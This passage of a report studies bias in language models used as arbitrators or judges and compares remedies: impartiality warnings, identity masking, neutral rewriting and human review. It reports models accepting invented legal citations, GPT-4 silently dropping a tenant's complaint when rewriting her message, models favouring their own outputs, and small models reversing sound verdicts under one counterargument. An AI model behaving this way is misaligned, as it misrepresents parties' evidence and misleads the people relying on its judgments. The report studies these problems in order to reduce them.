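The changes in position bias are small and go in both directions. Some may be noise, since three tests of essentially the same review on Claude gave consistencies from 91.2% to 92.6%. The wording of the warning could also matter, because it instructed the model to reconsider if it was leaning toward the first answer by default, but not if it was leaning toward the second. Claude models favored the second-listed party in the legal disputes, so this warning could have pushed Claude further toward the second answer. Yin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

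The warning worked much better than the review against invented citations. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude got wrong with the ordinary prompt, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. When the review failed, the model had typically identified a citation as false but still rated its first verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. This suggests that an arbitration service should warn the model about impressive-looking authorities before it reads the submissions. However, the test used factual questions with known answers, and the gain could be smaller in a dispute where some of the citations are real.

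Instructions have reduced other biases in some models but not in others. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), researchers told models to act as an unbiased analyst and ignore dialect. The gap in bias scores between speakers of standard and African American English fell from 2.03 to 0.67 for Claude Haiku but rose from 1.19 to 1.47 for Llama 3.2. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be neutral did little to reduce their preference for themselves, and did not reduce it at all in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Posner and Saran had similar difficulty when they tried to add a bias by making GPT-4o respond to sympathy.

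A service could instead tell the model to restate both cases before deciding, or to argue for the losing side before confirming its verdict. Yin and colleagues tested neither instruction. Restating both cases might reveal a point the model had overlooked, but the model would still have to restate one case first. Arguing for the losing side could be risky with a small model, because several small models acting as judges in the legal experiments changed most of their verdicts after reading one opposing argument. Such a model might reverse sound verdicts as readily as unsound ones.

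### Hiding identities

Identity masking replaces identifying details with neutral labels, so it can reduce only the biases that depend on those details. It doesn't affect position bias or the advantage of having a better advocate. It could help reduce bias from sympathy if someone also removes irrelevant personal facts, such as one party having a sick child.

Masking is rarely complete. A mention of pregnancy reveals a party's sex, and dialect can suggest race. Even the thorough masking in *Poli-Bias* didn't always hide which countries were involved.

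More thorough masking also removes more of the information the arbitrator needs. Without the countries' names, a model can't tell which treaties apply. If the labels hide who is the landlord and who is the tenant, the model can't tell who had to repair the leak. A clerk could remove the identity but keep the legally relevant fact, for example by writing that "Country X has ratified the treaty". But the clerk would then be deciding which facts are relevant, which is part of the arbitrator's job and something the parties may dispute.

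The replacement labels can introduce their own bias. When Zheng and colleagues labeled two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", an early version of Claude favored the first in 75.0% of comparisons and never favored the second. When they renamed the assistants, it favored the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%. Much of the apparent position bias was therefore a preference for a name. Renaming made almost no difference to GPT-4, and all of these models are old, but the service can easily remedy such a preference by giving each label to the claimant in half of its cases and to the respondent in the other half.

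### Rewriting statements in a neutral style

Masking does not remove differences in how the two parties write. To reduce them, a service could convert both submissions to the same format or have a model rewrite them in the same style.

Converting both parties' texts to the same format is the safer change. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five models chose the formatted version of an answer 73% to 97% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The study recommends giving all texts the same format before judging, but did not test whether this removes the bias. In arbitration, removing headings and bullet points would lose little except tables and other layouts that make figures easier to follow.

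Rewriting a party's sentences can change the evidence. If the customer writes "I think the paint started peeling in May", a smoother version might drop "I think", which turns a doubtful memory into a firm claim. A rewrite can also remove something a party wants to say, as when GPT-4 softened the tenant's message and dropped her complaint that the landlord had ignored her. Some of Priest's rewritten complaints also had changes that could affect the remedy, despite the instruction to keep every fact. Letting each party approve the new version would catch some of these errors, but a party who knows the language poorly is the least likely to notice them.

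Rewriting also can't supply an argument that a party never made. Even if two statements are equally polished, one party could have selected facts and applied the law much better than the other, and that difference is harder to remove without taking over the other party's case.

### Human review

A human arbitrator can correct a biased draft, but the amount of bias that remains depends on how often the arbitrator simply adopts it. Suppose a model's drafts favor contractors in 60 of 100 evenly balanced disputes. If the arbitrator adopts 80% of the drafts regardless of which side they favor and decides the remaining disputes evenly, contractors win:

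0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58

In that case, review reduces a ten-point advantage to eight points. To halve the advantage, the arbitrator would have to decide half of the disputes independently of the draft.

In individual cases, people have caught some problems and missed others. Westermann and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's draft message about the broken camera seemed to blame the seller, so a mediator could have changed it before sending. The arbitrator in Quebec signed an award that cited four nonexistent decisions. A service could measure how strongly drafts influence arbitrators by giving them the same file with a draft favoring either the claimant or the respondent, chosen at random, and comparing their awards.

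An arbitrator could reduce the influence of a model's draft by writing a brief provisional decision before reading it. This takes more time, but any disagreement between the two would show which issue needs a closer look. Review would also work better if the model decided the case in both orders and the arbitrator could see whether the verdict changed. With the large commercial models in the legal experiments, this check would flag 11 to 18 of every 100 disputes, but it would not flag a consistent preference for women or contractors.

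Human reviewers have biases too. In the debates about detective stories, Liu and colleagues found that people chose the side using a deliberate manipulation 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, although different stories may account for some of that gap. Judges in the war crimes appeal responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o did not. Human review is more promising for biases that affect people less than models, such as those involving formatting and text written by chatbots.

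### The remedies compared

A remedy that reduces one bias can leave another in place or increase it. In *Judging the Judges*, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5% but increased its preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no preference. Overall totals can hide a bias that appears only in some disputes. When Lee and colleagues gave models two opposing roles, the answers that fully took one side were split almost evenly between the two sides across all pairs of roles. But in a conflict over whether to write in plain language or with numbers, 22% of answers fully took the plain-language side and almost none took the other. A service therefore needs to repeat the swap test for each bias and each type of dispute after any change.

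In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, and the type of material is in brackets. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the remedy works or from related experiments.

| Remedy | Order of the parties | Gender, country or personal story | Writing and skill in argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-order tie rule | Removes the average advantage (inferred) but leaves 11% to 58% undecided (flip rates tested on disputes) | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
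| Stronger model | Fewer flips, though a lean can remain (tested on texts and disputes) | No consistent improvement (tested on criminal sentences) | Large commercial models are often harder to sway (tested on disputes) |
| Panel of models | Helps if members lean in opposite directions (inferred) | Keeps any tilt the members share (inferred) | Keeps any tilt the members share (inferred) |
| Instruction to be impartial | Small changes in both directions (tested on texts) | Uncertain (inferred) | Large gains against invented citations (tested on texts), mixed results on dialect (tested on ratings of speakers) |
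| Identity masking | No effect (inferred), but labels can add a bias (tested on texts) | Reduces bias to the extent that it hides the details (inferred) | No effect (inferred) |
| Neutral rewriting | No effect (inferred) | May hide dialect (inferred) | Reduces differences in style but not in substance (inferred) |
| Human review | People may have the same bias (tested on debates, with a weak design) | Can introduce sympathy (mixed results in tests on judges) | People are less drawn to formatting (tested on 30 pairs of texts) |
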